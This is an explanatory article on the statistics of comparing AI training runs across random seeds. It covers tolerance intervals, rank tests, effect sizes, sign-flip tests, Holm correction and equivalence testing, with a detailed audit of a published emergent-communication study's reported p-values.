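A confidence interval for a mean describes the average over all possible seeds, but a user who will train one agent wants to know how that agent might turn out. For this, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which should contain a stated share of individual runs with a stated confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of five scores contains at least half of all possible runs with 81% confidence, but at least 90% of them with only 8% confidence. It takes 46 runs for the range to contain at least 90% of possible runs with 95% confidence.

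Medians of five runs are uncertain too. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to discover a puzzle's hidden rule. To test whether learning earlier rules helped with later ones, they ran each experiment with five seeds and summarised each set of runs by the median time to learn the rule. A median suits this measure because an agent that never learns the rule has no finite time but still counts as the slowest. With five runs, though, even the full range of times is only a 94% confidence interval for the true median.

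### When someone needs a yes or no

Researchers can use an interval to decide whether to claim that one agent is better than another. If a 95% interval for the difference between two designs excludes zero, the matching test rejects at the 0.05 level. Requiring that the designs' separate intervals not overlap is much stricter. For two equally precise means, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. With several designs, intervals need a correction for the number of comparisons, just as p-values do.

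When someone has to choose between two agents that cost the same, the one with the higher estimated mean is the better bet, even if the p-value is 0.4. Significance matters when wrongly claiming a difference would do more harm than missing one, for example because other researchers would build on the claim.

### Effect sizes beside H

A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the number of runs, so researchers should report the size separately. For the Kruskal-Wallis test, a common measure is epsilon-squared:

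$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{H}{N-1}$$

Epsilon-squared is the share of the variation in the joint ranks that lies between the designs. In the running example it is 8.78/14, or 0.63. With few seeds, it can be well above zero even when the designs are identical. H then averages $k-1$, so epsilon-squared averages 2/14, or 0.14, for three designs with five runs each. It also cannot reach 1, because ranks within a design always differ, and complete separation gives 0.89 here. A corrected version, $(H-k+1)/(N-k)$, averages zero for identical designs and gives 0.57 for the example. Software often calls the corrected version eta-squared, so a paper should give the formula.

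Epsilon-squared summarizes the differences among all the designs but doesn't show which one is ahead. For each pair, the probability of superiority (the probability of improvement on a single task) suits the rank tests, and the difference in means shows the size of the gap, which ranks leave out. The intervals below use Welch's method and are not corrected for the number of pairs.

| Pair | Difference in means (95% interval) | Probability of superiority | Mann-Whitney p-value after Holm |
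|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 18.2 (11.1 to 25.3) | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| C over B | 18.0 (−7.5 to 43.5) | 0.92 | 0.063 |
| B over A | 0.2 (−25.3 to 25.7) | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The last row shows why both measures are useful, since B usually beats A although their means are almost equal.

### Permutation tests on scores

A permutation test can also use the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and so compare means without assuming normality. For B and C, 8 of the 252 ways to divide the scores between them give a difference in means at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.032, compared with 0.097 from the t-test. The score of 31 falls in one group or the other in every division, so it raises the permutation test's p-value only if other divisions produce differences at least as large as the observed one.

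If the runs come in pairs, the researcher flips the signs of the paired differences instead. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study reinforcement learning of language models, including training in which a coin toss decides whether the model gets a reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues treated training seeds as the units of replication and noted that 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent seeds.

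In one comparison, Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints (saved states) of the model OLMo-2, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of training text. Both checkpoints solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. The team then trained each one from four seeds with rewards for correct answers.

| Seed | Earlier checkpoint (%) | Later checkpoint (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
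| 2 | 3.5 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 |

If the checkpoints respond identically to training, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. There are 16 ways to assign signs to four differences, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give a total as far from zero as the observed 103.5. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, which is the lowest this test can give with four pairs.

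An unpaired Mann-Whitney test on the same eight scores would give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, because every run of the later checkpoint beats every run of the earlier one. Pairing restricts the rearrangements to swaps within a pair, which raises the smallest possible p-value.

| Seeds per design | Smallest p-value, paired sign flips | Smallest p-value, unpaired Mann-Whitney | Most comparisons for which sign flips can pass Holm's first threshold |
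|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 | none |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.0079 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 0.00004 | 12 |

With five seeds, a common number in reinforcement learning, a two-sided sign-flip test can never reach 0.05.

### Holm's correction across 290 tests

Mao and colleagues applied Holm's correction both within seven families of 10 to 150 tests and across all 290 tests together. They chose these analyses after seeing the results, and they point out that the correction cannot account for earlier choices of hypothesis and protocol. For a separate experiment, they specified six tests in advance.

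Some of the results depended on how many tests were in each family. With random rewards, checkpoints from a later phase of the original training finished 17.3 percentage points above earlier ones on average, and they finished higher with all eight seeds. The p-value was 0.0078, the lowest possible with eight pairs, but the family had 12 tests, so the adjusted value was 0.094. A ninth seed in the same direction would have lowered it to 0.047.

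The comparisons of correct with random rewards were even less likely to reach significance. At one checkpoint the average gap was 86 points, yet the p-value was 0.125 and the adjusted value was 1. Mao and colleagues had trained eight seeds with random rewards but only four with correct ones, so pairing left half of the random-reward runs unused. An unpaired test of four runs against eight can give a p-value as low as 2/495, or about 0.004. The adjusted value of 1 is therefore not evidence that correct rewards made no difference.

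One result remained significant after every correction. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions used in training with random tokens and gave random rewards. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem in one condition and removed it in the other. The average absolute change in accuracy was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 points without it. The change was larger with the instruction in all 32 paired seeds, so the p-value was $2/2^{32}$.

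But that result measures the size of the change, not whether it was an improvement. With the instruction, the best run's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while average accuracy fell by 3.0 points. The paper's headline results use the best run from each set, and a maximum tends to rise as researchers add seeds. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the best run estimates neither average performance nor a limit on what the model can do.

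The sign-flip test also has assumptions beyond equal means, as Mao and colleagues explain. The two scores in each pair must be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, or the differences must be independent and symmetric around zero. If one design collapses in a few runs and a steady design has the same mean, the differences are not symmetric, because many small ones favour the first design and a few large ones favour the second.

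### When a shared seed links two runs

Pairing helps if a seed that is good for one design also tends to be good for the other. If both designs have variance $\sigma^2$ and their scores under the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Pairing by seed halves the number of runs needed when the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, apart from a small loss in degrees of freedom, but doesn't reduce it when the correlation is zero.

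The correlation depends on what the seed controls. In an earlier experiment by Mao and colleagues, the seed also selected the evaluation questions, and the same untrained checkpoint scored from 9% to 20% depending on which questions were selected. Comparing two methods under the same seed removes that variation. A seed that fixes the level layouts of a game or the order of the training data can help in the same way.

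Using the same seed doesn't guarantee any such link. If two networks differ in size, one uses more random numbers than the other to set its starting weights, and every later random choice can differ unless the program keeps separate random number sequences. In reinforcement learning, the agents' training data soon diverge as well. Kwok and colleagues' networks diverged after a change to a single weight, even with identical randomness.

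The link between paired runs can be weak, as it was in Mao and colleagues' planned experiment. In each of 16 replicates, two checkpoints trained on the same responses, with the same random rewards and the same starting values for the added weights. Calculated from the final scores in the paper, the correlation between the two checkpoints is 0.13 with one source of responses and 0.02 with the other. Sixteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but there is no sign here that pairing reduced the noise. Sharing the responses and rewards was still useful because it ruled out better responses or luckier rewards as the cause of any difference.

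A researcher should therefore decide whether to pair runs based on how the experiment is set up, before seeing the scores. If the seed fixes something that matters to both designs, a paired test makes use of it. With more than two designs, the matching choice is the Friedman test rather than the Kruskal-Wallis test. If the seed only labels the run, the runs are independent and an unpaired test is appropriate.

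In the same experiment, a test and an interval also seemed to disagree. With one source of responses, the later checkpoint gained an average of 10.7 points more than the earlier one, with a bootstrap interval of 3.3 to 19.0. The planned sign test gave a p-value of 0.21, with 11 differences favouring the later checkpoint and 5 favouring the earlier one. Both results can be right because the interval is for the average difference in gain, whereas the sign test ignores the size of each difference.

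### Seeds that are not training runs

Some papers report seeds that a reader could easily mistake for training runs. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four copies of a small language model to cooperate by sending messages. They compared conditions with paired t-tests on six seed means and applied the Bonferroni rule within each family of tests. Each condition had only one training run, and the six evaluation seeds were repeated tests of that run on the same 32 problems.

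When the copies shared a reward, they combined privately held numbers correctly in 93% of attempts, compared with 13% when each was rewarded only for its own answer. In a maze task, the groups beat four independently trained searchers by 9.4 points, with a standard error of 3.1. That difference was significant before the Bonferroni correction but not after.

The standard error reflects only variation between tests of the same trained models. Suppose training runs also varied with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, as Reveron-Fonseca's agents did. The standard error of the maze result would then be about 8.6 points, so a result of 9.4 points could plausibly be due to chance. The 80-point gap on the number task would still be convincing. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that more training runs could change some of their findings.

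Their effect size, $d_z$, has the same problem. It is the mean of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation, and it reaches 11.15 for the number task. If they had tested each model on four times as many problems, the six means would have varied about half as much and $d_z$ would have roughly doubled, even with the same agents.

In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "seed" for a forum post that starts a conversation. They gave the same posts to different pairs of language models and compared the replies using McNemar tests with Holm's correction. McNemar tests count only the posts on which two conditions disagree. The pairing is meaningful here because both conditions respond to the same text. One model hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in only 16% of its replies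 to a differently trained model. With up to 100,000 posts, the random choice of posts hardly affects the results. However, each training recipe is represented by one finished model, so the data cannot show how much a model's behaviour would vary if someone repeated the recipe.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

For A and B in the running example, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.98, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −25 to 26 points. The data are compatible with either agent being far better. The p-value is high because the observed difference is small compared with its very large uncertainty, so it is not strong evidence that the agents are equal.

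Counting non-significant results can therefore mislead. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with 100 people on 30 tasks, with 100 answers per model for each task. For the eight tasks with numerical answers, they used the Kruskal-Wallis test followed by Mann-Whitney tests with Holm's correction. They then counted the tasks on which each model did not differ significantly from people. The counts ranged from zero to four, which they took as further evidence that the models rarely matched human decisions.

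The significant differences support that conclusion, but the count is a poor measure of agreement. When adding a restaurant tip, Gemini 1.5 averaged 18.9% and people averaged 19.1%, yet the difference was significant, presumably because the tips were distributed differently around those averages. When dividing students into two groups, GPT-4o produced an average gap in test scores of 4.6 points and people produced one of 6.2, but that difference was not significant. With 10 answers per model instead of 100, the same models would have counted as agreeing with people on more tasks.

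A long list of non-significant results is not much better. Suppose a researcher compares two designs in 30 independent conditions with five runs each, and 29 of the t-tests are non-significant. If the designs were identical in every condition, at least 29 tests would be non-significant about 55% of the time. If the designs differed by half a standard deviation in every condition, this would still happen about 15% of the time, because each test has only an 11% chance of detecting such a difference. The result therefore favours equality by less than four to one. Combining the conditions in one analysis would reveal much more than counting significant results.

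### Testing for equivalence

To show that two designs perform about equally, a researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least that large. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first design is better by at least the margin, and one to rule out that it is worse by at least as much. If both reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

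The 90% interval for the difference between A and B runs from −19.6 to 20.0 points. We could therefore conclude only that the two designs differ by less than about 20 points, which is of little use when C leads both by 18.

Showing that two designs are equivalent usually takes many runs. If scores are normal and the designs are identical, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about $17(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs per design, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the equivalence margin. A margin of one standard deviation requires 18 runs per design, and a margin of half a standard deviation requires 69. The margin can also be a win rate, which suits a rank-based analysis. Showing that neither design wins more than 60% of pairings takes about 143 runs per design.

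A non-significant Kruskal-Wallis test cannot show that three or more designs are equivalent, for the same reason that a non-significant t-test cannot show that two are. The researcher would need an equivalence test for every pair, but can run each at 0.05 without Holm's correction because the claim that all the designs are equivalent requires every test to succeed. This takes more runs than testing a single pair, since one inconclusive pair is enough to block the claim.

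## 2023 to 2026: the full procedure in a study of emergent communication

Olaf Lipinski, Adam Sobey, Federico Cerutti and Timothy Norman used the Kruskal-Wallis test, Conover-Iman comparisons and Holm's correction in *It's About Time*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026. The study examines what neural agents need in order to refer to the past in a language they invent themselves. The first version, *On Temporal References in Emergent Communication*, from October 2023, already had the main result, but its main text used no rank tests.

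### A game of describing objects

Lipinski (2025) explains in *Temporal Dynamics in Emergent Communication* that a language agents develop for themselves can be more efficient than one people design, because it needs no words for anything outside the task. Researchers also hope these languages will help them learn how human languages evolved.

The usual task is the referential game, in which the sender describes a target object and the receiver picks it out from a set. In this study, each object is a list of eight numbers that stand for attributes such as colour, and each attribute has eight possible values. A message has up to five symbols from an alphabet of 26. The receiver chooses between the target and ten other objects, called distractors, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time.

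People often describe things by their position in time or space, with words like "yesterday" or "next to". Linguists call this deixis, or pointing through language, as Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) note in *Speaking Your Language*. In the referential game, an equivalent message would mean "the same object as four rounds ago", whatever that object was.

### Three types of agent

All three agent types use an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory as it reads a sequence. They differ in what they treat as a sequence.

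- **Base** is the standard design in this field. Its LSTM reads each object as a separate sequence of length one, so it remembers nothing from one object to the next.
- **Temporal** reads a whole batch of objects as one long sequence, so its memory carries over between rounds.
- **TemporalR** has both kinds of LSTM and combines their outputs.

Lipinski and colleagues trained each type with two losses, a loss being the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The regular loss penalises only wrong choices of object. The other also requires the receiver to output how many rounds ago the target last appeared.

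They also used two training environments. In the ordinary referential game (RG), every target is random. In the temporal version (TRG), a target repeats one from the last eight rounds with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. With ten random seeds for each combination, the design has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 runs, each of which trains one sender and one receiver.

After training, they tested every pair in six environments.

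| Test environment | Targets | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| RG | Random | Random |
| RG Hard | Random | Differ from the target in one attribute |
| TRG | Often repeated | Random |
| TRG Hard | Often repeated | Differ from the target in one attribute |
| Always Same | Each object appears ten times in a row | Random |
| Never Same | No repeats | Random |

### Measuring references to the past

To find temporal messages, Lipinski and colleagues count how often the agents use each message for a repeated object. For a message $m$ and a distance of $n$ rounds, the score is

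$$M_n(m) = 100 \times \frac{\text{uses of } m \text{ when the target is the same as } n \text{ rounds ago}}{\text{all uses of } m}$$

Suppose the targets are x, y, z, y, y, y, x. The fifth and sixth targets each repeat the one before. If the sender uses a message only in those two rounds, that message scores 100% for $n = 1$. If it uses the same message all four times the target is y, that message scores 50%. A run counts as having developed temporal references if at least one of its messages scores 100%.

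Three other measures describe the structure of the language. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It is high if, for example, the messages for "blue circle" and "blue triangle" resemble each other more than either resembles the message for "red square". Posdis measures whether each position in a message describes one particular attribute. Bosdis measures whether each symbol keeps its meaning wherever it appears in the message.

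### The case for rank tests

Lipinski and colleagues chose the Kruskal-Wallis test because ANOVA assumes normally distributed scores, which they could not guarantee. They followed it with Conover-Iman comparisons and the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

The study's supplement includes normality tests. Each of the three measures of language structure was tested for every combination of agent type, loss and training environment, which gives 36 p-values. Seventeen are below 0.05, whereas we would expect about two if all the scores were normally distributed. Some other entries in the normality tables are undefined, apparently because all the scores in the group were equal.

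The tests therefore support the stated reason, although with groups this large, ANOVA would probably still be reliable under moderate departures from normality. The paper does not say whether the aim was to compare mean scores or win rates.

### Accuracy and language structure

All the agents learned the game. Accuracy was above 95% in the ordinary RG environment, about 72% in RG Hard and about 85% in TRG Hard. Base agents gained as much from RG Hard to TRG Hard as the others did, although Lipinski and colleagues had expected temporal references to help when targets repeat. Repetition seems to make the task slightly easier even for agents that cannot refer to it.

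The table gives the corrected p-values for differences in accuracy between the agent types.

| Test environment | Base and Temporal | Base and TemporalR | Temporal and TemporalR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Same | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| Never Same | 0.000005 | 0.24 | 0.0005 |
| RG | 0.000001 | 0.21 | 0.0002 |
| RG Hard | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.0002 |
| TRG | 0.00001 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| TRG Hard | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

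Temporal differs from the other two types in five of the six environments. The table does not show the direction of these differences, but in the first version, agents with only the sequential LSTM were less accurate than the rest. The differences must be small, since the paper describes the accuracy of all the agents as very similar.

Topographic similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2 for every type, which is low compared with the 0.4 that earlier research considered high.

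### What counted as one observation

The paper does not report how many scores went into each test. This matters because each trained pair played thousands of rounds, and treating rounds or messages as independent observations would be pseudoreplication. For the accuracy scores, we can work out the number from the printed p-values.

When groups are equal in size, all Conover-Iman comparisons in a table share one standard error, so for any three groups the largest $t$ must equal the sum of the other two. On TRG Hard, the corrected p-values are 0.676719, 0.724056 and 0.763523. Dividing them by Holm's multipliers of 3, 2 and 1 gives the uncorrected p-values. The $t$ value for each of these depends slightly on the degrees of freedom, and the largest equals the sum of the other two only with about 476 degrees of freedom.

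The same calculation works for the tables that compare the four combinations of loss and training environment within one agent type. It gives 116 degrees of freedom for Base agents on Always Same and on Never Same. Since the degrees of freedom equal $N - k$, this corresponds to 120 runs in four groups of 30. That matches the design, in which each combination has three repetition rates with ten seeds each. Each accuracy score therefore came from one run, which is the correct unit.

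### A fourth type of agent

Three agent types with 120 runs each would give 357 degrees of freedom, not 476. Four types would give 480 − 4 = 476.

An earlier version of the supplement includes a fourth type, Attention, which the published tables leave out. The web page for the study's public code, olipinski's *Temporal Referential Games*, still lists options for it. For two of the temporality scores, the p-values for Temporal against TemporalR are the same in both versions to six decimal places. Removing a type and repeating the analysis would normally change them, because it changes the joint ranks and the number of comparisons. The published tables omit Attention's rows and columns but seem to keep p-values calculated with its scores.

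This would explain a contradiction in the results for TRG Hard. According to the supplement, all the Kruskal-Wallis p-values for accuracy across types are below 0.001, yet every pairwise p-value for TRG Hard is at least 0.68. With three groups of 120 runs, these results cannot both be true, because an omnibus p-value below 0.001 would mean that at least one corrected pairwise p-value was below about 0.004. But a clear difference between Attention and the other three types could make the omnibus test significant even if those three were alike. Judging by their pairwise $t$ values, a test of those three alone would give a p-value of about 0.45.

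The omnibus result for TRG Hard therefore gives no reason to think that Base, Temporal and TemporalR differ in accuracy. It also shows the dependence on other algorithms that Benavoli, Corani and Mangili described, although readers of the published article cannot see that the fourth type, Attention, was included. The other p-values between types probably depend on Attention too, but the very small ones would be unlikely to change much without it.

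### Pooling twelve settings

The 120 runs of each type cover twelve settings, with ten seeds each. The settings combine two losses, two training environments and three repetition rates. The repetition rate should not affect training in the ordinary game, where all targets are random, so some of the twelve settings are effectively the same.

The settings affect the scores. Agents that trained on the temporal game with the additional loss were about one percentage point less accurate than the others. For most comparisons between this group and the other three within a type, the supplement prints a p-value of zero.

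Pooling doesn't favor any type here, because each has the same mix of settings. But it makes the tests less sensitive, since they treat differences between settings as random variation between runs. If a quarter of the runs score four standard deviations lower than the rest because of their setting, the standard deviation of the pooled scores is twice as large as within a setting, and a test of means needs about four times as many runs to detect the same difference between types.

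A pooled test can also miss a type that does better in some settings and worse in others. A better analysis would use Conover and Iman's version of the Friedman test for several runs per block, with each setting as a block. This would keep all the runs and compare agents only with others trained under the same conditions.

The comparisons within a type have a different weakness. One group is far from the other three, and Conover-Iman p-values tend to be too small under this kind of partial null. For example, the supplement gives a corrected p-value of 0.041 for two groups of Base agents on RG Hard. (It labels both "Base RG", but one is presumably the group that trained on TRG with the regular loss.) If the outlying group scored below all the other runs, a standard error based on the other three groups would raise this p-value to about 0.09.

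### Where the text and tables disagree

The main text says that differences between the agent types in posdis and bosdis are not statistically significant. The supplement supports this for posdis, with pairwise p-values of 0.27, 0.29 and 1, but contradicts it for bosdis. There, the p-value is 0.003 for Base against Temporal and 0.032 for Temporal against TemporalR, both below the paper's threshold of 0.05. Only Base and TemporalR do not differ significantly (p = 0.81).

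The supplement also reports pairwise comparisons after two omnibus Kruskal-Wallis tests that were not significant, one for posdis across the agent types (p = 0.10) and one for accuracy on TRG Hard within the Base type (p = 0.061). Under Conover and Iman's procedure, the researcher should have stopped after those omnibus tests. The extra comparisons produced no significant results, since none of the pairwise p-values in either table is below 0.05 (the smallest is 0.087). The supplement includes a warning about the omnibus result for posdis, but it compares the p-value with 0.001 instead of the 0.05 used in the main text.

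The results for topographic similarity are harder to interpret. All three types differ significantly, with corrected p-values of 0.001 or less, yet the paper concludes that temporal references do not harm the structure of the languages. Both could be true, because tests on large groups can detect very small differences. In a direct comparison of two groups of 120 runs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a win rate of only about 62%.

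However, Lipinski and colleagues would have needed an equivalence test to show that there is no effect. They also point out that temporal messages may artificially lower all three structure scores, because a message that means "same as before" does not describe the object's attributes. A lower score would therefore not prove that the language was less structured.

### 0% against 97 to 100%

The main finding is much clearer than any of these comparisons. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one message scored 100% as a temporal reference.

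| Agent type | Regular loss | With the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal | 100% | 100% |
| TemporalR | 98.66% | 97% |

Each run either develops temporal references or does not, so a researcher can compare the counts directly with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of such a split arising by chance. In each of the twelve settings, all ten Temporal runs succeeded and all ten Base runs failed. The p-value for one setting is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. A Bonferroni correction for all twelve settings raises it to about 0.0001.

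Across all 120 runs of each type, the 95% interval for the true success rate is below about 3% for Base and above about 97% for Temporal. The choice of test, correction or pooling makes no practical difference to this result. The 2023 version reported the same contrast between 0% and 100% without relying on rank tests.

According to the paper, Temporal and TemporalR do not differ significantly. This is plausible because Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.25 if three of TemporalR's 120 runs failed and none of Temporal's did.

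The result for Base agents also follows largely from their design. A Base sender has no memory of earlier objects, so its message cannot depend on whether the current one has appeared before. If it always sends the same message for the same object, the first use of any message in a test cannot be for a repeat, so no message can reach 100%, whatever the loss. In Always Same, each object appears ten times in a row, and in six of those rounds the target is the same as four rounds earlier. A message that only describes the object should therefore score 60% for $n = 4$, which is the highest score that any Base message reached.

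Almost all the agents with a memory across rounds developed messages that refer to the past, even when they trained on the ordinary game without the additional loss. In Always Same, one TemporalR pair used the same message for twelve different objects, and only after each object's first appearance. The pair sent that message in nine of every ten rounds, which is hard to explain except as a reference to the past.

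The 100% criterion is less convincing for agents with a memory than this example suggests, because the definition sets no minimum number of uses. With a 50% chance of a repeat from one of the last eight rounds, at least 6% of targets match the one from four rounds earlier. A message used only once therefore has at least a 6% chance of scoring 100% by accident. If a run contained 100 such messages, at least one would almost certainly qualify. This error can affect every type of agent except Base agents, whose messages do not depend on earlier rounds. Testing untrained Temporal agents, or requiring several uses of a message, would show how many of the successes are real references.

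### What the public files leave open

The tests on the temporality scores are the hardest to check. The formula gives one score per message, and the paper does not specify whether the tests used one summary score per run or the score of every message. Using every message would make the p-values far too small. The paper prints almost all of these p-values as zero, so readers cannot recover the degrees of freedom as they can for accuracy.

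The number of runs behind the success rates is also uncertain. The design implies 60 runs for each combination of agent type and loss, but a rate of 98.66% is impossible with 60 runs, because 59 successes give 98.33% and 60 give 100%. According to olipinski's page, the experiments also varied the message length, the alphabet size, the range of earlier rounds and a penalty for long messages, while the article lists only one value for each. The success rates may therefore include runs that the article does not describe.

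The page names the notebook used to analyse the results, but according to its instructions, users must supply the data from their own training logs. Lipinski's 2025 *Dataset in support of the thesis 'Temporal dynamics in emergent communication'* lists code for the study and mentions no scores. One pass through the settings at a single repetition rate took about 28 hours on the original hardware, so repeating all three rates with ten seeds would take about 840 hours, or five weeks. A small file listing each run's settings and scores would have let readers check every test in minutes.
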